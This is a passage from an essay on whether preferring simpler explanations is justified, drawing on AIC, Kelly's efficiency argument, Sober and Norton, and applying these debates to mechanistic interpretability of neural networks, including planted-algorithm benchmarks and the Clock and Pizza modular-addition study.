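Testing the three-gate algorithm first could be a good policy even if networks are not simple and the algorithm is no more likely than its rival to be true. Simpler theories might predict better, or starting with them might lead to the truth with fewer mistakes along the way. Someone might also regard explanations as tools that only need to work.

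### Akaike's criterion

When we adjust a model to fit a sample, we fit the noise as well as the regularities. The noise will be different next time, so the model looks more accurate than it is. This is overfitting, and it tends to get worse as we add adjustable parameters. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large the exaggeration is on average. Given enough data and some standard assumptions, it is about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. His criterion corrects for it:

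AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. We should expect the model with the lower AIC to predict new data from the same source more accurately.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this result to defend simplicity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...* (1994). They argued that data can help us choose the form of a curve, because we can use them to estimate how accurately each form will predict. Philosophers had usually held that this choice has to rest on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory instead.

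Suppose we fit a two-parameter model and a six-parameter model to the same sample, and then to a sample ten times as large.

| Sample | Model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Simple | 2 | −102 | 208 |
| Original | Complex | 6 | −100 | 212 |
| Ten times larger | Simple | 2 | −1,020 | 2,044 |
| Ten times larger | Complex | 6 | −1,000 | 2,012 |

The simple model wins on the original sample but loses on the larger one. Four extra parameters that fit only noise would raise ln L by about 2 on average, regardless of sample size. The gain of 2 in the original sample is therefore no evidence that they capture anything real, but a gain of 20 is strong evidence that they do. If the fit per observation stayed the same, the two models would tie at 412 with twice the original data.

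The same process produced the data in both comparisons. The simple model did better in the first because the sample was too small to set the extra parameters accurately. Kelly points out that even if God gave us the true theory, an oversimplified one might predict better, because the true theory could overfit our data. So a lower AIC suggests at most that anything the simpler model leaves out is too small to matter at this sample size. It isn't evidence that the model is true.

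Kelly also objects that AIC need not lead to the true theory even in the long run. If a parameter's true value is zero, AIC selects the model that includes it in about 16% of samples, however large the samples are. Forster and Sober claimed that AIC leads to accurate predictions, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows how different that goal is from finding the true theory.

A mechanistic explanation also has to predict what will happen when someone interferes with the network. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, note that the kind of accuracy AIC estimates doesn't extend to new interventions. A formula might predict cancer rates accurately from the number of ashtrays in a region but be badly wrong about the effect of banning ashtrays. AIC estimates accuracy on more data from the same source, and a ban changes the source.

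### Overfitting a sample of interventions

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson add that the predictive argument depends on randomness in the observations. Observations of a trained network usually have none, because running it twice on the same input with the same settings gives the same output. But an explanation can still overfit the experiments that researchers ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers ask only some of the questions they care about and answer each one using only some of the possible inputs. The explanation with the lowest error on this sample may do much worse on other questions and inputs.

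A researcher can run all 16 swaps of DIFFERENT in the XOR network, but nobody can run every possible swap in a language model. Suppose a program tests 1,000 candidate circuits on 20 randomly chosen swaps, and each circuit would mispredict 20% of all possible swaps. Each circuit has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of passing every test, so we should expect about 12 of them to pass. If the program used 100 swaps instead, we should expect practically none to pass.

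Limiting circuit size would reduce this risk, because there are fewer small circuits than medium-sized ones. But so would limiting the search to any other short list of circuits that the researchers drew up in advance. Kelly makes a similar criticism of a well-known theorem in machine learning, which seems to show that choosing short rules leads to reliable classification. The theorem holds because there are few short rules, and it would also hold for a small enough set of long rules.

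A finished circuit often has no adjustable parameters, but it may still need a correction for overfitting. Forster and Sober noticed a similar puzzle, known as the sub-family problem. We could fix every parameter of the six-parameter model at its best-fitting value for the original sample and call the result a new model. It has k = 0 and ln L = −100, so its AIC is 200, which is better than that of either model in the table. But it makes the same predictions as the fitted six-parameter model, so its better score can't indicate greater accuracy.

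*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only if we have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. A model we considered only because it fitted the data doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a circuit that a program found by searching for a good fit, even a small one, so researchers should test it on swaps that weren't used in the search.

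### Whether parsimony still helps prediction

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues reconsider the razor now that scientists successfully use very complex models, for instance to predict the shapes of proteins. They distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model is more parsimonious by constraints if it can fit fewer patterns of data, and more parsimonious by components if it has fewer meaningful parts. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious by constraints but not by components.

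The argument that simpler explanations predict better is mostly that they are less flexible, so they can fit fewer possible results. Interpretability researchers who look for small circuits measure simplicity by counting components, but a circuit with more attention heads isn't always more flexible.

Even parsimony by constraints can help or hurt, depending on whether the simplifying assumptions are right. Dubova and colleagues compare an untested drug with aspirin. If most new drugs do nothing, we will predict better by assuming that an untested drug has no effect until we see one. But we know that aspirin affects the body in several ways, so we may predict better by assuming that it has several side effects. In both cases, we use background knowledge to decide how simple to make the model.

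Dubova and colleagues also describe double descent, in which adding parameters first makes predictions worse and then makes them better again. To illustrate, they fit polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to data from a cubic curve, and those of degree 3 and 1,000 both predict well. AIC can't explain this, since it assumes many more observations than parameters. They suggest that common fitting methods tend to find smooth curves among the many that fit. The models may therefore still be simple in a way that counting parameters doesn't detect. They leave open how well such models predict in entirely new settings, and a novel intervention could easily create one.

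Leaving out a component can also change what the remaining ones seem to do. In one of their examples, the estimated relationship between a LEGO set's price and the minimum age on its box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. Similarly, a circuit that omits an attention head could misrepresent what the remaining heads do.

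Simple models can also mislead scientists about which experiments to run. In a computer simulation by Dubova and colleagues, simulated scientists started with incorrect models and gradually improved them. Those who chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those who used their current model to choose, whether to confirm it, refute it or compare it with a rival. This is only a simulation, but it is a reason to be careful about using a simple explanation to decide which parts of a network to examine.

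### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly rejects the usual defences of Occam's razor but offers his own. He argues that if we always choose the simplest theory the evidence allows, we will reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible in the worst case, even if the truth is complex.

His simplest example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. We have to say what the total will be without knowing when the last one will appear. After a long enough silence, anyone who wants to be right has to settle on the number seen so far, because otherwise they would never be right if no more particles came.

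Suppose two particles have appeared. One person follows Ockham's razor and always gives the number seen so far. Another is tired of being proved wrong and guesses three.

| What happens next | Ockham's answers | Changes | Guesser's answers | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more particles | 2 | 0 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| One more, immediately | 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One more, after a long wait | 2, 3 | 1 | 3, 2, 3 | 2 |
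| Two more, each after a long wait | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

The guesser does better if the third particle appears immediately. But if there are n more particles, the person following Ockham's razor will change their answer at most n times, while the guesser might have to change theirs n + 1 times. Kelly compares the razor to a local resident's directions to the motorway. The resident can give every lost driver the same directions without knowing where any of them lives, and drivers who ignore the advice risk an extra U-turn.

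Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove a general version for "effects" that may take any length of time to appear but that nobody forgets once they appear. They define a theory's complexity as the largest number of simpler theories that the evidence could lead us through, one after another, before we reach it. They consider methods that eventually reach the truth and never choose a refuted theory. Under some technical conditions, such a method is always efficient if and only if it follows two rules: choose a theory only when it is the single simplest one left, and keep it for as long as that remains so.

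The theorem compares methods' worst cases among possibilities of equal complexity. It doesn't guarantee fewer changes of mind in every case, or even in most cases. It also doesn't guarantee a smaller overall worst case, because if there could be any number of particles, every method could have to change its answer any number of times.

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, explains how this definition of complexity avoids the problem with "green" and "grue". Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they switch to blue at some unknown time. Someone who says "all green" until a blue one appears will change their mind at most once. Someone who predicts a switch in 2050 might have to change their mind when it doesn't happen, and again when blue emeralds appear later. These counts don't depend on which words they use, but they do depend on which possibilities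 are considered. If either all emeralds were grue, meaning that they switch from green to blue in 2050, or they stopped being grue at some unknown time, the same reasoning would favour "all grue".

Counting the attention heads that contribute to a behaviour is much like counting particles. A researcher removes heads one at a time while trying new texts, and records each head whose removal changes the output at least once. She may take a long time to find a head that matters only for rare texts. Under Kelly's rule, she should claim only the heads she has found so far. If two equally small circuits pass her tests, she should choose neither until she has evidence that separates them.

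Fitzpatrick notes that Kelly's argument can't justify choosing between theories that fit all possible data, and Kelly accepts this. So the rule doesn't help a researcher choose between the two XOR algorithms if ordinary outputs are her only evidence. If she can also swap activations, she has little need for a rule meant to guide a long search.

### Whether efficiency justifies confidence

Kelly argues that avoiding changes of mind is relevant to knowledge, against the obvious objection that it is only a matter of convenience. He starts from verification, which everyone agrees has to do with knowledge. If we can verify a claim, we are guaranteed to reach the truth with at most one change of mind, since we can say "no" until the proof arrives and "yes" afterwards. If one change is relevant to knowledge, he argues, it would be odd if a second or third were not. Fitzpatrick agrees that critics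 shouldn't simply dismiss the argument as pragmatic.

Fitzpatrick's own objection is that Kelly gives us no reason to trust the theory we hold now. Passengers board a plane because they are confident that the accepted theory of aerodynamics will still work tomorrow. Another theory could fit the same evidence but predict that planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly's argument supports choosing the accepted theory because that policy limits our changes of mind on the way to the truth, but it gives no reason to think the accepted theory is more likely to be right about tomorrow's flight. Fitzpatrick adapts this objection from Wesley Salmon's criticism of Karl Popper, who held that passing severe tests is a reason to prefer a theory but not a reason to expect it to succeed in future.

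Fitzpatrick suggests two replies that Kelly might make. One is that nobody has solved the problem of induction and all attempts to connect simplicity more directly with truth have been circular, so perhaps we should accept Kelly's appeal to efficiency because nothing better is available. Fitzpatrick agrees that the other attempts have failed, but he doesn't think this makes Kelly's account adequate, because science relies on its best theories to make predictions, and an account that doesn't justify confidence in those theories doesn't justify using them this way.

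The other reply is that we could get a measure of confidence by assigning degrees of belief to theories in whatever way leads efficiently to the truth. Fitzpatrick answers that we would have chosen those numbers to serve a long-run goal, so we still couldn't infer from them whether tomorrow's prediction is likely to be right.

Fitzpatrick seems right about anyone who has to act on an explanation now. If an engineer plans to remove three heads to stop a model from producing some kind of text, she needs to know whether this will work on the next thousand texts. Knowing that her method would eventually correct a mistake doesn't help her with that. But his objection is strongest if, as Kelly believes, simplicity is all that supports our best theories. Fitzpatrick mentions Sober's view that the real support often comes from background knowledge. If the engineer is confident because of what she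 knows about how training shapes networks, Kelly's argument could still explain why she should test small circuits first.

### Explanations as tools

On the pragmatic reading of truth set out at the beginning, an explanation is a simpler surrogate for the network, and we judge it by its average error on the questions we choose. A formula that predicts cancer rates from ashtrays is a good surrogate if we only want to predict, but a bad one if our questions include the effect of banning ashtrays. Someone who wants to control a network therefore has to include questions about interventions.

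It also matters what we compare a surrogate with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could tell better than chance whether a review was positive, presumably because random weights still preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

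The classifier is simple and its predictions are useful, but the network has not learned to recognise positive reviews. The paper therefore recommends repeating an analysis on a network that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as a copy with random weights. Pragmatists need this test as much as realists do, because without it neither can tell whether a useful result depends on anything the network has learned.

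*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who wants to find the algorithm a network implements needs evidence that singles it out, so realists have to deal with identifiability first. They can still believe that the network implements a particular algorithm. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

This settles most of what the two sides would do in practice, but a realist might still worry that researchers will choose questions that favour the explanation they like. The paper admits that its approach can't prevent this and asks only that researchers declare their choices so that others can judge them.

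On this view, simplicity is a restriction on which explanations to consider, or a prior over them. If the restriction is too tight, every explanation it allows will fit badly, and if it is too loose, many incompatible ones will fit well. The paper accepts simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow down the explanations, but notes that the simplest one isn't always unique. For example, two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

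Suppose a researcher decides to consider only algorithms with at most three gates, and finds that the three-gate algorithm fits the XOR network's outputs. She would be misleading readers if she reported this as a discovery that the network doesn't use SAME, because her rule excluded the five-gate algorithm before she looked. She can say that three gates are enough to predict the outputs, and that may be all she needs if she only wanted to predict them.

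### When a shorter description explains better

If explanations are tools, people have to be able to use them, and a shorter description isn't always easier to use. Dubova and colleagues mention a formula that can draw anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant when a single number is changed, so it is extremely hard to say what the number means. A large model in which each input affects only a few parts may be easier to follow than a small one in which every part responds to many different inputs.

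Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to account for both costs. The representation cost R is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and how they connect. The interpretation cost I is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts that people understand. Suppose someone rewrites a network M in a more compressed form M′ that computes the same thing. The new form gives an explanation at least as short overall if and only if

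R(M) − R(M′) ≥ I(M′) − I(M).

The number of bits saved in describing the parts must at least equal the number of any extra bits needed to interpret them. This follows from adding the two bit counts.

One example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour, with two options for each. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each block or connection in the diagram counts as 16 bits.

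| Description of the classifier | Blocks and connections | Weights | R in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate blocks, with the colour block also reading the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate blocks, with the colour block reading only its own input | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits, 16 for a connection and 64 for eight weights, so it improves the explanation as long as it adds no more than 80 bits to the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues say it adds none, because the colour block no longer depends on the animal pathway. That is plausible, but they don't measure the interpretation cost, which they describe as subjective.

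Removing the connection is also correct only if those eight weights made no difference. Whether they did is the same kind of question as whether the XOR network's output is unaffected by SAME, and saving bits doesn't answer it. Gauderis and colleagues do require a compressed form to be faithful, but in the looser versions of their method only the overall output has to match, within some tolerance. Under that standard, someone could replace the five-gate XOR algorithm with the three-gate one and save bits, even if the network used five. Stricter versions require each part to match as well, but they can miss a mechanism that is spread over several parts.

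### Simplicity as a hope

Gauderis and colleagues also describe how to guarantee that compression helps, by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code never gives a shorter description to something harder to interpret, every compression will satisfy the criterion. But this is true by construction, and whoever designs the code must already know what people find easy to interpret.

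Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. Here the prior expresses the conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a system like this. Even someone who believes the conjecture can't use it directly to tell which of two understandable mechanisms a network uses, because it is only about what people can understand.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest that readers who don't believe the conjecture treat it as a "pragmatic *hope*". They borrow the luckiness function from the theory of description length. It produces short descriptions if the network has the structure we hoped for. If it doesn't, the code is less efficient than it could have been, but there is still a guaranteed limit on how much longer the descriptions can get.

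This makes the preference for simplicity easier to defend, but it gives up the claim that simplicity is evidence. In the earlier example, a description 3 bits shorter gave the three-gate algorithm odds of 8 to 1. If a researcher treats those odds as her degree of belief, she should be about 89% confident in the three-gate algorithm before running any swaps. If the odds express only a hope, the 3 bits are a reason to try that algorithm first, but they don't justify any particular level of confidence.

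## Can past success justify preferring simplicity?

A researcher who wants more than a hope could look at the record. If scientists who preferred simple theories have usually been right, she might trust the preference without knowing why it works. Huemer sets out an argument of this kind, which in a slightly rearranged form runs:

1. Science has been highly successful at finding truths.
2. Preferring simpler theories is a central part of scientific method.
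3. The best explanation of the success is that scientific method tends to lead to the truth.
4. So the preference for simplicity probably tends to lead to the truth.

Huemer notes that even if this argument persuades us, it doesn't explain why simplicity should have anything to do with truth. If we don't know why preferring simplicity has worked, it is hard to tell whether it will work in a new subject.

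### Which part of the method earned the credit

Science could be reliable even if preferring simpler theories contributed nothing, because scientists also repeat experiments, improve their instruments and check each other's work. To give simplicity some of the credit, we need cases where scientists chose the simpler of two theories that were about equally good in other ways.

People often cite special relativity as a past success of preferring simplicity. In the older theory of Lorentz and Poincaré, light travels through a medium called the ether, and rods moving through the ether shrink. Einstein's theory had no ether. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* points out that Einstein's theory had other advantages. The older theory relied on several ad hoc patches. It also implied that only measurements made at rest relative to the ether are accurate without correction,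 and that nobody can detect motion relative to the ether. Physicists therefore had good reasons to prefer Einstein's theory even if they didn't care how many things it posited.

The encyclopedia gives a fairer test from the study of where species live. In 1761 the naturalist Buffon proposed that areas separated by natural barriers have distinct species. There were exceptions, such as remote islands that share species with distant continents. Darwin and Wallace explained both the pattern and the exceptions by supposing that species slowly spread and then evolve apart, and that winds, currents or floating ice occasionally carry a few individuals across a barrier. Their opponents thought the land had changed. Some proposed ancient land bridges, and in the 1950s Croizat appealed to drifting continents and rising mountains.

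Darwin and Wallace's theory posited fewer things, and the rival theories weren't clearly better in other respects on the evidence then available. Geologists have since established that continents move, so anyone who had used parsimony to deny this would have been wrong, though declining to assume it would not have been a mistake. The movement of continents also doesn't settle how any particular species came to live where it does.

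It is also hard to tell from scientists' choices which kind of simplicity they preferred. The encyclopedia mentions the philosopher John Burgess's proposal that scientists try to avoid multiplying causal mechanisms, not entities in general. If he is right, their record may support explanations of a network that use fewer mechanisms, but not ones that merely use fewer attention heads.

### One success and one failure

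Newton's argument that gravity keeps the moon in its orbit is among the best cases for preferring simplicity. The moon accelerates towards the Earth at about 0.0027 metres per second squared, and it is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. If the force on it weakens with the square of the distance, the acceleration at the Earth's surface would be 60², or 3,600, times as large. That is about 9.8 metres per second squared, which is how fast a dropped stone accelerates.

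As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Newton then applied two of his rules of method, which were to admit no more causes than we need and to assign the same cause to the same kind of effect. He concluded that one force acts on both the moon and the stone. Physicists still think falling stones and the moon's orbit have a common explanation, although general relativity has replaced Newton's.

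However, the earlier argument for a common cause is enough to support Newton's conclusion without a general preference for simplicity. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated forces matched so closely.

Physics also provides a case where the simpler theory was wrong. In the early 20th century, physicists thought that matter consisted only of protons and electrons, and that electromagnetism was the only force they needed to explain the atomic nucleus. They later had to add neutrons, neutrinos and the strong and weak nuclear forces.

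The neutrino shows how hard it is to classify past cases as successes or failures for parsimony. Nolan's example of a success was the decision to posit one neutrino in each decay rather than ten smaller particles. But the earlier picture had no neutrino, so the same episode counts as a failure if we compare one particle with none. A defender could say that nature is simple at a deeper level despite its many particles, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes the claim too vague to test.

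### Whether successful predictions show truth

We can observe that a theory predicts well but not that it is true, so the premise that science has found truths needs a further argument. Scientific realists usually argue that it would be a miracle if a radically false theory kept making accurate predictions. Their opponents answer that many very successful theories have turned out to be false.

Some successful predictions don't depend on a theory of the mechanism, even if a realist is right that the successful theories were at least approximately true. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton describes a chart that the engineer Lewis Moody published in 1944. It gives the drop in pressure when fluid flows through a pipe, based on the fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the pipe's diameter and roughness. The chart condenses the results of many experiments into a few curves. Engineers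 can rely on it because other pipes behave like the ones in those experiments, but they can learn little from its success about what happens inside a turbulent fluid.

Similarly, a record of algorithms can't support claims about mechanisms if researchers checked those algorithms only against networks' outputs. We need cases where someone found out what the mechanism was.

### Failed simple theories

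Even if nearly all successful theories were simple, their simplicity might not have helped them succeed. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories with the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | Simple theories | Complex theories |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 90 | 10 |
| Failed | 810 | 90 |
| Success rate | 10% | 10% |

Here 90% of the successful theories were simple, but only because 90% of all the theories were simple. Knowing which of two theories was simple would not help a scientist choose the one more likely to succeed.

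The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we can often produce as many unsuccessful simple theories as we like. If y = 2x is the correct law, then y = 3x, y = 4x and so on are just as simple but wrong. The useful comparison is between simple and complex theories that fit the same data, but historians rarely have a complete list of those theories.

The successes may also be unrepresentative if scientists made progress mainly on problems with simple solutions and left the others alone. Interpretability researchers could easily do the same by publishing only the behaviours for which they found a small circuit. Some of Quine's causes of apparent simplicity, such as scoring simple hypotheses more leniently, would bias the record further.

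A narrower claim comes from Theo Kuipers, who suggests that scientists grow to like whatever features the successful theories in their own field have had, because people tend to like what they have seen often. A physicist's taste for a certain kind of symmetry would then reflect what has succeeded in physics, whether or not nature in general is simple. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Kuipers gives no direct evidence that scientists acquire their tastes this way. Even if they do, scientists who see only the successful theories can't learn how often simple theories succeed, because they never see the simple ones that failed.

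### Whether the argument is circular

Huemer worries that using science's past success to justify preferring simplicity may be circular in two ways. First, we may believe that science has found truths because this is the simplest explanation of its accurate predictions. Second, we may use simplicity when we decide that the best explanation of science's success is that its method leads to the truth. Someone could instead explain the success by a long series of lucky accidents, a different one for each theory. If we reject this explanation because it is needlessly complicated, we are relying on the preference we wanted to justify.

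Defenders can reply that there are two kinds of circular argument. An argument is premise-circular if it assumes its conclusion as a premise, and nobody should accept a conclusion on that basis. It is rule-circular if we must use a rule to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The second worry is only about rule-circularity, since no premise of the argument states that simplicity indicates truth. The argument could also have counted against simplicity, because if simple theories had done very badly, the simplest explanation would have been that the preference for them was unreliable.

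This reply works best with an externalist view of justification, which Huemer mentions as a possible way out but doesn't pursue. Externalists hold that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the person using it can't show that it is reliable. We seem to accept something like this for memory, because we can't check our memories over time without remembering the results of earlier checks. On this view, if preferring simplicity is reliable, someone can use it to learn that it is reliable.

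The counter-reply is that bad rules can support themselves in the same way. For example, a gambler might always expect the opposite of what has happened so far. If he has lost nearly every bet, his rule implies that it is about to start working. He reaches this conclusion without assuming it as a premise. The rule didn't guarantee it either, because after a long run of wins he would have expected the rule to fail.

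People who prefer complicated explanations can also keep that preference after it repeatedly leads them to false predictions. The simple explanation for their failures is that their rule for choosing explanations is bad. But they can blame each failure on a different accident, and by their rule this explanation is better because it is more complicated.

An externalist can say that these arguments fail because the rules behind them are unreliable, while the argument for simplicity succeeds if simplicity is reliable. That may be correct, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out which rules are reliable. A rule-circular argument can show people who already trust simplicity that their views are consistent, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that simplicity is reliable.

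Huemer mentions another possible way to avoid circular reasoning, which is to use one kind of simplicity to defend another. We might accept that scientific method leads to truth because this explanation unifies many separate successes, and then conclude that scientists are right to posit few entities. But this assumes that more unified explanations are more likely to be true.

### Sober and Norton on local facts

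In *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober (1994) rejects the argument from success's assumption that the preference for simplicity is one rule scientists use everywhere. He argues that parsimony can make a hypothesis more plausible only by affecting its prior probability or its likelihood, and that facts about the subject determine whether it does. Parsimony may therefore matter for unrelated reasons in different fields.

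In one of his examples, adult male musk oxen form a circle around the females and young when wolves attack. Some biologists thought this behaviour evolved because groups that did it survived better than groups that didn't. In 1966 the biologist George Williams proposed that each animal does what is best for itself. Against a predator the size of a wolf, a large ox does better to stand its ground and a small one does better to run, and the circle is the result. Williams preferred this explanation because it was more parsimonious.

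Both explanations would account for the circle, so Sober looks for a difference in their priors. A trait that benefits the group at the individual's expense can evolve only if groups differ enough from each other, and if they found new groups or die out before selfish individuals take over within them. Sober thinks Williams's appeal to parsimony was really a judgment that these conditions are rare in nature. If so, a low prior for the group explanation is reasonable until someone finds a species that meets the conditions. After that, parsimony is no reason to doubt it.

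His other example is about likelihoods. Sparrows and pigeons have wings and iguanas don't. He assumes that all three descend from a wingless ancestor. If sparrows and pigeons are the closest relatives, a single change could have given both of them wings. If sparrows and iguanas are the closest relatives, at least two changes are necessary. Many biologists prefer the first family tree because it requires fewer changes.

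Each tree has four branches. One runs from the original ancestor to the species outside the closest pair, another runs from that ancestor to the pair's own common ancestor, and two more run from there to the pair. Suppose a lineage has the same probability x of gaining or losing wings along any branch. Adding up the possible histories gives

P(data | sparrows closest to pigeons) = x(1 − x)²,

P(data | sparrows closest to iguanas) = x²(1 − x).

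The first is (1 − x)/x times the second. If x is 0.1, the data favour the parsimonious tree by 9 to 1. If x is 0.5, they favour neither tree, and if it were 0.9, they would favour the less parsimonious tree by 9 to 1. Sober adds that the less parsimonious tree can also be better supported when change is more probable on some branches than on others. So a biologist has to know something about how often wings evolve before concluding anything from the number of changes.

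Norton agrees with Sober and thinks that a good appeal to simplicity is shorthand for background facts that would take too long to state. Suppose we see a single line of alternating left and right bird tracks on a beach. We conclude that one bird made them, not two one-legged birds hopping in coordination. But if tracks cover the whole beach, we conclude that many birds made them, although one very active bird could have. A rule of assigning as few causes as possible would give one bird both times. We instead reach different conclusions because we know that flocks are common, and that one-legged birds and lone birds active enough to cover a beach with tracks are rare.

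Sober and Norton don't deny that parsimony can be a good guide. *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's later book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that on his view a parsimony argument needs some empirical assumption suited to the case, though it need not assume that the world is simple. If he is right, parsimony's success in physics or in the study of family trees isn't enough to justify relying on it for neural networks. Someone would also have to show that networks resemble those subjects in whatever made parsimony work there.

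Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, is more optimistic that past success carries over to new cases. One of his examples comes from Einstein's first paper on relativity. Moving a magnet near a wire produces the same current as moving the wire near the magnet, but physicists had explained one current by an electric force and the other by a magnetic force. Einstein proposed a single explanation for both. Lange argues that each such discovery is some evidence that other striking similarities also have a common explanation, to the extent that we have reason to think the explanations share a general structure.

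Lange gives such a record more weight when the shared feature is very specific and when only a few apparently different cases need to be unified. Two attention heads that make the same unusual mistake would therefore be better candidates for a common explanation than ten heads that all respond in some way to punctuation. In anthropology and sociology, the record counts against simplicity. Lange cites Wesley Salmon's remark that a very simple hypothesis in those fields may seem implausible because it is likely to be an oversimplification.

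Lange's view is close to Sober's in practice, because whether two explanations are alike depends on their subjects. Lange notes that Sober accepts prior probabilities based on how often similar hypotheses have been true. Both views suggest that a researcher who wants to appeal to past success should look for past success with networks.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

The best record would come from networks whose algorithms we know for some reason other than simplicity, and researchers can build such networks. Tracr compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. InterpBench is a set of transformers trained to carry out known algorithms. The training penalised a network when interchange interventions on it had different outcomes from the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

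Researchers have used networks like these to test methods for finding circuits. They compare the components or connections a method picks out with those that belong to the planted algorithm. This measures how well the method recovers the right parts, not how often the simplest explanation is correct. A method could score badly because it searches poorly, even if the simplest explanation that passes the tests is always the planted one.

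To measure how often the simplest explanation is the true one, someone would have to take networks with planted algorithms and list, for each network, all the explanations up to a certain size that pass a fixed set of tests. They would then rank the explanations by a measure of simplicity chosen in advance and count how often the planted algorithm ranked as the simplest. It is unclear whether anyone has done this.

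Suppose someone found that the simplest passing explanation was the planted one in 18 of 20 networks (an invented figure). To interpret this result, we would first need to know how many explanations passed in each network. If only one passed, there was nothing to choose between, so that network should not count as evidence for preferring simplicity. If two passed in every network, choosing at random would have been right about 10 times out of 20, so 18 would be well above chance.

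Such a result would largely avoid the circularity Huemer describes, because the researchers would know which explanations were true from having planted the algorithms, without inferring it from simplicity. They would still have to assume that new networks resemble the old ones. Even if the 20 networks were a random sample of all those the compiler could produce from programs of that kind, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 68% to 99%.

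The result would be a good reason to prefer the simplest passing explanation of another network from the same compiler whose program was chosen in the same way, but a poor reason to prefer it for an ordinarily trained network. People who write programs for a benchmark usually write short ones. In the invented case, perhaps they planted the shortest algorithm they knew in 18 networks and deliberately planted a longer one in the other two. The score of 18 out of 20 would then reflect their choices. If they had planted the longer algorithm in every network, the same preference might have scored zero.

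A compiler may also give each step of a program its own components, while ordinary training can spread a step over many components or produce several copies of it. Networks trained to match a planted algorithm are more realistic because training sets their weights, but people still choose the algorithm. To apply the record of past success to ordinary models, we would need evidence that ordinary training favours the same sort of algorithm as benchmark designers do. Counting successes on planted algorithms can't settle the separate question of whether training is biased towards simplicity.

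### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers can also study small networks that nobody has steered towards a particular algorithm. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the count restarts after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned modular addition and worked out its algorithm, which later became known as the Clock.

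Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many other networks trained on the same task don't use the Clock, although it was natural to expect that they would. They trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58. In the networks they analysed most closely, training placed these numbers around circles in the space of activations. A number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing.

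The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb.

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, and their halfway point lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the point is on. The resulting score is approximately

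|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another.

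Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, which mixes the two inputs in proportions that depend on what they are. The other had constant attention, which always mixes them in the same proportions. The researchers used two main tests to tell the algorithms apart.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's position affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the second's. It should be close to 100% for the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two positions, but not for the Clock. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. It typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for the Clock.

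| Test | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

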